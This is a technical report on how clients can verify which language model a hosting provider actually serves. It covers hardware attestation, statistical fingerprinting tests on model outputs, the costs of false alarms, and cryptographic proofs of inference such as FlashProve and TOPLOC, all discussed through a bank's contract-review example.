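Attestation moves trust from the operator to the company whose keys verify the quote, which for TDX is Intel. A flaw in Intel's hardware or firmware could allow false measurements, and Tsyrulnikov states that such a flaw would void every guarantee that depends on those measurements. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both certifies the evidence and runs the machines. Nitro can still protect the bank from its own administrators, but it can't provide independent evidence about Amazon.

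Li and colleagues' threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. Researchers have also published physical attacks on attestation, in which someone with direct access to a machine undermines the evidence it produces. A cloud company has direct access to all its machines, so physical security matters most when the company itself is under suspicion.

The CPU's quote also doesn't automatically cover a GPU. Li and colleagues ran their protected service entirely on a CPU, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form. A large model normally runs on GPUs, which receive the weights and do most of the arithmetic. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have a confidential mode and can produce their own attestation. Tsyrulnikov's receipt covers only the CPU, and his draft forbids presenting it as evidence about the GPU. The bank would have to verify both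 devices and confirm that the measured program sends its work to that same GPU.

Another approach keeps the trusted part on the CPU and checks the GPU's work. Li and colleagues describe Slalom, a 2019 system that gives the large matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU and tests the results with Freivalds' check. When the GPU returns C as the product AB, the CPU picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass if the random values come from a large enough range. Slalom reveals the weights to the GPU, which would be unacceptable for a secret model, but M's weights are public.

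Li and colleagues report that requests to their service took 0.94% longer than direct inference. They timed the service's requests remotely, but the model ran inside the same trust domain in both cases, so the figure measures the time added by network connections and request handling, not by TDX itself. They cite a 2025 study by Chrapek and colleagues as a reason to test each combination of hardware and settings. That study measured Llama 2 on TDX, on SGX (an earlier Intel technology) and on confidential GPUs. The bank would need to time M on its own machines, with and without protection, to learn how much the protected hardware slows it.

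Attestation also needs a reference value. The bank has one for M but not for `gpt-5.6-terra`, because it can't hash that model's weights. If OpenAI attested its servers and published a digest of the weights, the bank could tell whether the model had changed since the bank last evaluated it. It would still have to trust OpenAI's claim that the digest belonged to the model OpenAI had described.

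## Can a client recognise the model from its answers?

A client can often recognise a completely different model from a few hundred answers, without the provider's help. A copy of the right model with rounded weights is much harder to detect, as is a substitute that answers only some of the requests. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which changes its answers. A test strict enough to detect close relatives of the claimed model will therefore also wrongly flag some honest providers.

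### How a test compares answers

Suppose the bank stops running M itself and pays a hosting company to run it. The company provides no attestation, so the bank sees only answers. Coslett's measurement wouldn't help, because it needs activations from inside the server. The bank could instead test the answers, which usually takes four steps:

1. Collect reference answers from a trusted copy of the model. M's weights are public, so the bank can run its own copy. For a closed model, the reference comes from the developer's official service, as in the audit of shadow APIs.
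2. Send questions to the endpoint.
3. Calculate a distance between the endpoint's answers and the reference answers.
4. Accept the provider's claim if the distance is no greater than a threshold, and reject it otherwise.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two sets of answers from the same model will differ. The test can therefore reject an endpoint that serves the claimed model (a false rejection, or false alarm) or accept one that serves something else (a false acceptance). Raising the threshold for rejection makes false rejections rarer and false acceptances more common.

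The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent. It is useful for comparing tests, but the bank could choose another threshold if one kind of error would harm it more. Some studies instead report a test's power, the probability that it detects a particular substitution.

### A test that asks for random words

Language models asked to choose at random favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o divided its answers mainly among 37, 42 and 57.

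Bruckner based a test on this tendency. He wrote ten short tasks, such as naming a random colour, animal or city, and translated them into four languages to get 40 probes. He gave each model each probe 30 times, or 15 times if the model was expensive, and allowed only one-word answers. A model's fingerprint is its 40 answer distributions, one for each probe.

To compare two distributions, he uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let p be the reference distribution for one probe, q the endpoint's distribution, and r = (p + q)/2 their average. Then

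JSD(p, q) = H(r) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The endpoint's score is the average over L probes:

s = (1/L) Σ JSD(pᵢ, qᵢ)

The bank accepts the claim if s ≤ τ, where τ is the threshold.

Here is an invented example with two probes and two endpoints that both claim to serve M:

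| | M's reference answers | Endpoint A | Endpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 42 (80%), 37 (20%) | 42 (60%), 37 (40%) | 42 (20%), 47 (80%) |
| Random colour | Blue (90%), green (10%) | Blue (70%), green (30%) | Blue (50%), green (50%) |
| JSD for the number | | 0.035 | 0.639 |
| JSD for the colour | | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| Score s | | 0.041 | 0.393 |

For endpoint A, the average distribution is 70% and 30%, with an entropy of 0.881. The two original distributions have entropies of 0.722 and 0.971, which average 0.846. A's score is the difference, 0.035. With a threshold of 0.25, the bank would accept A and reject B. Most of B's score comes from the answer 47, which M never gave.

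Bruckner measured the error rates on 165 models available through OpenRouter in July 2026. He split each model's answers into two halves and compared them, which gave 165 genuine trials. He then compared each model with every other model, which gave 27,060 impostor trials. The median score was 0.140 for genuine trials and 0.463 for impostors. Using fewer probes made the test cheaper but less accurate:

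| Probes | Queries, at 15 per probe | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few probes. Even with all 40, the test would reject about 12 of the 165 models when comparing each with itself, and it would accept about one wrong model in 14. However, an audit with 16 probes costs a few cents at most.

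The bank should probably expect more false acceptances than the table shows. Most impostor trials in it compare unrelated models, but a provider that wants to save money may well choose a smaller or older relative of M. Related models tend to have similar fingerprints. When Bruckner guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbour, he was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

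He also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, because their hidden reasoning can change the final word. Some flagship models used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer without showing any reasoning, so he excluded those too.

### The same model from two providers

The genuine trials compare a model with itself on the same service at about the same time. The bank would have the harder task of comparing its own copy of M with a copy on somebody else's servers.

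Bruckner could test this because OpenRouter often sends requests for one model to several providers. He found 31 models with enough answers from at least two providers, which gave him 34 pairs to compare. The median distance between providers of the same model was 0.227, higher than the 0.140 within one model's own answers but less than half the distance between different models.

He summarises the accuracy as an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen impostor scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine endpoint. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.971 when the reference and test answers came from the same mix of providers, and 0.880 when they came from different providers.

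Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of impostor pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by describing these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. For example, the versions of GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI had a distance of 0.392, below the impostor median of 0.463. The description does fit the most extreme pair, two providers' versions of a small Llama model, which had a distance of 0.716.

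He doesn't accuse any of these providers of substitution, since updated weights, authorised quantisation or caching could also explain the differences. Nobody outside the companies knows which pairs used the same weights. If all of them did, a threshold strict enough to exclude 95% of impostors would reject 29% of honest pairs.

### Rounded copies and mixed traffic

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several methods on harder substitutions. They first trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy. Even with 10,000 training examples for each version, the classifiers were only 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and about 80% for models of different sizes in one series.

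Other simple checks did little better:

- **Asking the model what it is.** Models often named their family or developer, but fewer than 5% of questions about size or precision got a reliable answer. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama usually changed even the family name.
- **Running a benchmark.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On another benchmark, the 8-bit copy did better than the original.
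- **Comparing exact answers.** A model that always picks its most probable token should, in theory, repeat its answers exactly. But across 100 questions, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from Cai and colleagues' own copies of the same models. Differences in GPU arithmetic and server software probably explain this.

Cai and colleagues also tried the equality test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares whole answers token by token. It sometimes distinguished a 70-billion-parameter Llama from its 8-bit copy when the copy answered every request. But when the copy answered only 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%. Since they had set the false alarm rate at 5%, the test was no more likely to flag a provider that mixed in the copy this way than an honest one.

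A stronger method uses log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found them sensitive enough to reveal quantisation, though they also varied with the hardware and software. The bank could use them to check M only if the hosting company supplied them. In March 2025, OpenAI gave customers log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock gave none.

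The number of queries needed to find a partial substitution depends on how distinctive the substitute's answers are. Suppose the provider sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute that always answers with a word M never uses. The bank would miss the substitution in m queries with probability (1 − ε)^m. To keep that probability below 5%, the bank needs 29 queries if ε is 10%, and 299 if ε is 1%.

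If M sometimes uses the same word, the bank has to detect a small change in the word's frequency, so a tenfold drop in ε requires about a hundred times as many queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves that, for tests that ask for random output, the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε when the models are easy to distinguish and to 1/ε² when they aren't.

In an audit experiment in *SLICE* (2026), two models replied so differently to prompts for random output that a single reply was strong evidence of which one had answered. But that auditor already knew both models, whereas the bank doesn't know what the hosting company might use instead of M.

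### Allowing for honest settings

Even a provider with exactly the right weights makes many choices about how to run the model. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It may also add a presence penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared, or a system prompt that the customer never sees. Providers rarely document these choices.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether any of a range of legitimate settings could explain the endpoint's answers, rather than comparing them with a single reference. Its null hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers the claimed model under all of those settings. The test works because a change of temperature shifts all the answers together, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces a few answers that remain unusual for the claimed model even after allowing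 for its settings.

The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and proceeds in four steps:

1. Run each returned answer through a local copy of the model and calculate the surprisal of each token, −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave it.
2. Add up how far the surprisals exceed their expected values, and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's score, z. An answer that exceeds the expected total by 18 when the standard deviation is 5 has z = 18/5 = 3.6.
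3. Find the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift that the provider's settings caused.
4. Count the answers with z above 3, and flag the endpoint if there are too many.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest batch of 200 answers would contain 0.27 of these unusual answers on average. But Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, and had to allow between five and eight unusual answers to keep false alarms below 5% in every configuration. A provider that used a substitute model for 10% of requests would return about 20 substitute answers in a batch. With a limit of seven, the test would catch the provider only if at least eight answers looked unusual.

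The researchers audited 26 honest endpoints, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter. The test's false alarm rate did not exceed 6.9% on any endpoint. Because they had no access to a provider's routing, they simulated partial substitution by mixing a substitute's real answers with answers they generated from the claimed model. The table shows how often the test detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

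| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
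| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test works very well against unrelated models and worst against the previous release. The first two rows use the same substitute from different providers, but the detection rates for long answers are 69% and 0%. In the second case, the detection rate rose to only 7% with 400 requests and a 25% substitution rate. How a provider serves the substitute can therefore matter as much as which model it is.

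Under the same rules for honest settings, two published tests, the equality test and one that ranks each answer among reference answers, caught none of the 10% substitutions of the previous Qwen release or the related Gemma model. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both tests to the comparison, so either may be able to do better.

The results also depend on which settings the auditor considers honest. When Mei and colleagues left presence and repetition penalties off the list of honest settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Another Qwen provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list included a default system prompt, but evidently it wasn't similar enough to the provider's.

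The list also contained rounded copies of the models. This suits a customer who doesn't mind quantisation, but the bank's strict rule excludes them. The test almost never flagged the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints. Across five 4-bit Gemma endpoints, the share of long-answer audits it flagged ranged from 2% to 53%, though some of these endpoints also had unusual settings. The bank could remove rounded copies from the list, but the classifier results suggest that text alone may not be enough to distinguish them from the original models.

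### Testing which tools a model picks

Hidden system prompts change a model's wording more easily than its decisions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this in *AgentProv* to test models that can call tools, such as a calendar or an email service. They offer the model several tools that do the same job and record which one it picks. They shuffle the tools and give them descriptions of similar length so that the layout doesn't influence the choice.

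The AgentProv test uses 20 such tasks and runs each 50 times, for 1,000 queries in all. The distance T is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' choice frequencies. To set the threshold, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the reference and the endpoint and recalculates T. If the original T is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the test rejects the endpoint. This limits false rejections to about 5% when the two models make the same choices.

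Wang and colleagues compared 36 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. The test rejected all 630 pairs of different models and accepted each of the 36 when it was compared with itself. The equality test did just as well, so these results don't show that tool choices identify models better than text does.

The advantage appeared when they added a system prompt to five models without changing the weights. Every rejection in this experiment was a false alarm:

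| System prompt added | Equality test | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A short standard sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The 7% figure is a rough estimate. The trials involved only five models, and even if all 15 were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. But the difference from the other tests is large, and their problem is common. Wang and colleagues compared the number of input tokens that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the number the official format should produce, and 44% didn't match. Extra tokens can be a sign that a provider has added a hidden prompt. The bank could run the same comparison before treating a failed test as evidence of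 substitution.

AgentProv is much weaker against partial substitution. If the provider uses the claimed model for a fraction q of requests, the difference in choice frequencies is multiplied by 1 − q. T squares that difference, so the expected signal is proportional to (1 − q)². At a substitution rate of 50%, the signal is a quarter of its strength under full substitution, and at 10% it is a hundredth.

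In the experiments, when GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o, the test rejected the endpoint if the substitute answered at least 60% of requests but accepted it at 50%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a provider has to use the genuine model for much of its traffic to avoid detection. That limits the savings, but a provider may still find it worthwhile to save money on half its requests.

AgentProv and API-TAIL have nearly opposite weaknesses. API-TAIL can detect many substitutes that answer only 10% of requests, but it may flag an honest provider that uses an unfamiliar system prompt. AgentProv tolerates most added prompts but can miss a substitute that answers half the requests. The bank could use both, but it would then have to handle false alarms from both.

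### Recognising the model behind a coding agent

A coding agent leaves a longer record than a single answer or tool choice. The program that connects the model to files and commands, known as the harness, logs each file the model reads, each edit it makes and each test it runs. The method in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* uses three small programming jobs to look for differences in these logs:

- The agent fixes a bug, and the log shows whether it checks its work without being told to.
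- A test fails because of a temporary fault, and the log shows whether the agent investigates or simply tries again.
- A test contradicts the written instructions, and the log shows which of them the agent follows.

Each job has a normal and a changed version, so one fingerprint requires six runs. The method converts the logs into 272 measurements and finds the closest match among fingerprints from known models.

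The method identified the correct model out of 24 in 91.4%, 98.9% and 96.3% of cases in three different agent harnesses. It needed separate references for each harness because the same model behaves differently in each.

The bank's problem is harder because the hosting company might use a model that isn't in the reference collection. To test this, the study registered 16 models and left four others unregistered for the final evaluation. Across the three harnesses, the method mistook these unknown models for registered ones in 11.7% to 15% of cases, and it correctly recognised and accepted registered models in only 71% to 76% of cases. In another experiment, a different way of setting the threshold reduced false acceptances to 2.5%, but the method then correctly recognised and accepted registered models in only 59% of cases.

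All these results assume that one model does the whole job. The study didn't test agents that send different steps to different models.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, and it is better than some honest endpoints achieved in these studies. But suppose an auditor tests 1,000 honest endpoints every day. The expected number of false alarms is

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 per day, or 3,650 per year

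If a daily test had a 1% false-positive rate and its errors were independent, an honest endpoint would have only a 2.6% chance of going a year without a false alarm (0.99^365 ≈ 0.026). At Bruckner's equal error rate of 7.3%, testing 1,000 honest endpoints a day would raise about 73 false alarms daily.

The value of an alarm also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose the auditor tests another ten endpoints that do serve a substitute, and the test catches 90% of them. Each day would bring about nine correct alarms and ten false ones, so an alarm would be right slightly less than half the time:

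9 / (9 + 10) ≈ 47%

The bank has only one endpoint to watch, so a daily test with a 1% false alarm rate would produce three or four false alarms a year. The bank could investigate each one, but letting a single failed test shut down the review service would be unwise.

Repeating a failed test helps if the error was due to chance. An honest endpoint would fail two independent tests with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, so the 1,000 endpoints would produce about 37 double failures a year instead of 3,650 single ones.

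But many false alarms aren't due to chance. In the API-TAIL audits, 23 of the 26 honest endpoints had false alarm rates below 1% for both short and long answers, whereas the provider with its own system prompt failed nearly every audit with long answers. That provider would usually fail a second test too, because the prompt would still be there. The bank would have to learn the provider's settings, add them to its list of honest configurations and retest. Each addition to the list may also make it easier for a substituted model to pass.

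### Why a provider that recognises the test weakens it

These tests assume that the provider treats the bank's test questions like any other request. A provider that recognises them could send them to M and use a cheaper model for everything else. The bank would correctly conclude that M had answered its questions, but it would not learn which model was reviewing its contracts. Cai and colleagues point out that published benchmarks and direct questions about identity are especially vulnerable to this tactic, because a provider can look for their wording.

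Researchers in several studies have tried to make the questions harder to recognise. Bruckner argues that requests for a random colour or city can be reworded endlessly, but he hasn't tested whether a model's fingerprint survives the rewording. Even if reworded, hundreds of requests for one-word answers might stand out from a bank's usual traffic. API-TAIL uses ordinary user prompts and needs only one answer to each, so its requests should be less conspicuous.

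Changing the questions also makes imitation harder. The AgentProv study trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks. The small model passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. The study tested only one pair of models, but the result suggests that auditors should keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

In *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) had similarly concluded that test images for image classifiers should look like normal ones and that auditors should use each image only once, so that a provider couldn't prepare for it. Their method detected modified classifiers with fewer than ten queries. A classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so one changed label reveals a modification. Language models vary their answers, so the bank needs hundreds of queries.

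The bank could apply API-TAIL to its real contract reviews instead of sending separate test questions, so the provider would have no test to recognise. The method needs only the prompts, the returned text and M's weights, all of which the bank has. Mei and colleagues tested it on general conversations, code and mathematics, so the bank would first have to recalibrate it on contracts.

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can add a secret signal to the output instead of looking for natural differences. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* proposes putting the signal in the short reasoning summaries that some services show with their answers. The auditor secretly assigns each model a set of words and trains an adapter that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. Anyone with the key to these word sets can count the words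 and check whether they fit the claimed model. But a provider might generate the summary and the answer separately, so a valid summary doesn't prove that the same model wrote the answer.

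## Can a provider prove that given weights produced a given answer?

A provider can prove this without revealing the weights, but making the proof currently takes far more computing than producing the answer. The most advanced system also works only on an integer version of the model, whose answers differ from those of the floating-point version that providers normally run. Attested hardware takes much less computing, but the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

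### From a commitment to a checked answer

Suppose OpenAI wanted to show the bank that `gpt-5.6-terra` had written a second opinion on a clause. The bank can't hash the model's weights because they are secret, but OpenAI could publish a weight commitment, a short value that binds OpenAI to one set of weights without revealing them.

Let W be the weights, x the request, y the answer and F the calculation that the model performs. The procedure has four steps:

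1. **Commit.** OpenAI picks a random value r, computes C = Commit(W, r) and publishes C. It can't find different weights that fit the same C, and nobody can work out W from C.
2. **Answer.** OpenAI runs the model on the bank's request and returns y = F(W, x).
3. **Prove.** OpenAI makes a proof that it knows values W and r for which C = Commit(W, r) and y = F(W, x) are both true.
4. **Verify.** The bank runs a program that takes C, x, y and the proof, and either accepts or rejects. The program doesn't need W.

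A digest also binds a provider to one set of weights, but the bank can only compare it with files, whereas the proof shows that the committed weights produced a given answer.

Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof. Completeness means the verifier accepts if the statement is true and the provider followed the procedure. Soundness means a cheating provider can't get a false statement accepted, except with a tiny probability. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

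The formal definition of zero knowledge uses an imaginary program called a simulator. The simulator has no access to W, but it can choose the verifier's random challenges in advance, which a real provider can't do. If the simulator can produce fake proofs that nobody can tell from real ones, the real proofs reveal nothing about W.

A useful proof should also be quick to check. *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), an article from the Argentine news site Infobae, lists this as a fourth property of Anthropic's system. Proofs with all four properties are called zk-SNARKs.

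The proof shows that F(W, x) equals y, but not that OpenAI originally used W to produce y. OpenAI might have produced y with a cheaper model and run W only afterwards to make the proof. This would not save money, because redoing the calculation later costs at least as much as doing it honestly, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*.

### How a short check can cover a long calculation

A large model performs billions of multiplications for each token, and the bank's computer can't repeat them all. The provider instead writes the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime, and the verifier tests these equations at random points.

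The test works because two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks one of p possible points at random, a false equation passes with a probability of at most d/p. With d = 1,000 and p ≈ 2^64, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A real proof combines many such tests, but checking a single random point can still expose an error anywhere in a large matrix multiplication.

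Some operations, such as the exponentials in an attention layer, aren't simple polynomials. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) handles them with public tables, and the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in the table. The system covers reward models, which score other models' answers during training.

The provider must not be able to predict the random points. The verifier can send them, or both sides can derive them by hashing the provider's earlier messages. Hashing lets the provider make the whole proof alone.

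Checking a proof takes little computation because the verifier tests only a few points. The provider still has to process every operation in cryptographic form, so producing the proof takes much more computation than running the model.

### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The code is open source, but Anthropic describes it as a research prototype and has not announced plans to use it for Claude.

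The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only part of its network for each token, in this case about 17 billion parameters. The test used a version with 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic. These are Anthropic's own measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests or so |
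| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary prompt processing | About 72 times across runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

The baseline in the last row is vLLM running the same model on eight H100s in an 8-bit floating-point format. The comparison covers only prompt processing. Providers also spend GPU time generating answers, so the overhead relative to their whole workload would be lower.

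At 110 tokens per second, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds to prove. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, cites 58.8 seconds for proving one new token after a prompt of that length. Batching probably explains the difference, since a prover can finish more requests per minute by handling many together than by handling them one at a time.

Even so, FlashProve is a large advance on earlier systems. Infobae, citing Anthropic, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, takes 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but hasn't published its code. In a talk at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how the gap between proving and ordinary inference has narrowed over the past two years. According to the workshop's summary, real-time proofs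 for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

The team used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that provably accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, so a bug in it could let a false proof through even if the theorem is correct. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

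The bank would have trouble using FlashProve today. Its 1,024-token window holds roughly 750 English words, too few for most loan contracts. It supports only mixture-of-experts models, so it might not work for M. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to make a proof could leak information about the weights.

### None of 192 ordinary replies matched

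Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's documentation compares the integer model with 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference. The researchers checked whether every token in each reply was the integer model's highest-scoring choice, and none of the replies passed. They scored the replies directly and didn't run the full cryptographic verification.

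This doesn't mean that the two versions usually disagree. Floating-point hardware rounds after each operation, and the integer version rounds differently, so the scores differ slightly. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight difference can change which one wins. Suppose the versions agree on 99% of tokens, independently at each position. The chance that a 500-token reply matches throughout is

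0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

A single mismatch makes an exact proof impossible. Many providers also choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, whereas FlashProve's exact check requires the most probable token every time.

An honest hosting company that served M in the usual way therefore couldn't prove that M produced its answers, and the bank couldn't distinguish it from a dishonest one. The company could serve the integer version instead, but it would have to give up vLLM's usual floating-point arithmetic and random sampling, and under the bank's strict rule the risk team would have to test and enrol that version separately.

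FlashProve has a more flexible policy that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. According to Ticong, this policy doesn't establish how the provider generated the text, and its usefulness depends on the limits the user sets. Limits loose enough to accept ordinary rounding may also accept a model closely related to M, a problem the bank already met when it tested answers.

Failed proofs can also weaken secrecy. Whether a proof fails depends partly on the model's hidden activations, so the pattern of failures carries information about them. Song argues that even a small failure rate would let an observer learn something about the activations after enough requests.

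### Proving the floating-point model

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, tries to prove the floating-point calculation itself. It is separate from Anthropic's project, and Song is an independent researcher.

FlashProve-Next records the inputs and outputs of the model's operations while the model runs normally. It later picks a random sample of operations and proves that each output is within a permitted rounding error of the correct result for its recorded inputs. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, small errors don't build up from layer to layer. In calibration runs on five models, the permitted errors caused no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert calculations.

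Sampling weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every response. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song considers the defaults sufficient to catch common forms of cheating, because answering with another model or rounding all the weights makes most of the calculation wrong.

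In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, the system accepted one honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including weights rounded to 4 bits, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. The result is promising because tests based on text alone struggle to detect rounded weights, but it comes from one small model and fewer samples than the full protocol requires.

The method is also slow. A full proof for the same model took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as the inference. Recording the operations slowed serving of a larger model by 1% to 13%, depending on the load. Song therefore proposes proving no more than 1% of responses. The faster of the system's two provers still lacks a complete proof of zero knowledge.

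### Cheaper schemes and what they give up

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) generates proofs for whole answers from smaller models. It takes the finished answer and proves that every token is the correct continuation of the text before it. This avoids proving a separate calculation for each token as the model generates it, which would make the proof's size grow with the square of the answer's length.

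DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer from Gemma 3 would take almost 12 minutes to prove. Spreading the work over several machines raised the maximum speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. A client can check a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Most of the authors work at Lagrange Labs, a company that develops such proofs.

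#### Checking a random path

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a small part of the calculation. Each neuron in a network computes an activation from the activations that feed into it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and φ is a fixed function. The provider has already published a commitment to the weights. For each request, the protocol works as follows:

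1. The provider sends the answer and a commitment to all the activations.
2. The client sends a random challenge, which determines a path from an output neuron back to the input.
3. The provider reveals the weights and activations needed to recompute each neuron on the path, with evidence that they match the commitments.
4. The client recomputes those neurons and rejects the answer if any of them is wrong.

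Testing isolated neurons didn't work well because a substitute's errors often appeared only in late layers. A path always includes late layers, and it ends at the input, which the client already knows.

Proving takes milliseconds rather than minutes. But revealing the values also reveals part of the model, so the protocol isn't zero-knowledge. That leak would be acceptable for M, whose weights are public, but probably not for `gpt-5.6-terra`.

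The main guarantee, other-model soundness, applies only when a provider runs a substantially different model and honestly commits to that model's activations. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the protocol detected such substitutes on every path tested. Attempts to forge activations also failed, but the team doesn't claim that every forgery would fail. A rounded copy of M might behave too much like M for the guarantee to apply.

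A provider that can cheat in any way could change a single neuron. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, checking one path would catch that change with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, so the client would need to check about 30,000 independent paths for a 95% chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

They also describe a version for clients that can use two providers, at least one of which is honest. If the answers differ, the client repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation until one step remains, which it can check itself. Narrowing down a trillion operations would take about 40 rounds.

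#### Fingerprints of activations

*TOPLOC* records fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Song describes them as encodings of the largest values in the final hidden layer, taking 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A 1,024-token answer would need about 8 kilobytes, compared with almost 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof. To check the fingerprints, someone with the same weights runs the prompt and answer through the model once and compares the results, allowing for small differences between GPUs. This is much faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens together.

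The bank could do this for M, but not for a closed model. It would also need to know any hidden system prompt. The fingerprint could still match if a provider let a cheaper model write the answer, then ran M over the finished text and submitted M's activations. The bank would therefore also need to check that M was likely to choose those tokens.

DiFR, a related method, compares tokens or compressed activations using the same random seed as the provider. Song cites an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights, which is far better than any test on text alone. DiFR would suit the bank's strict rule if the hosting company shared its seeds and settings.

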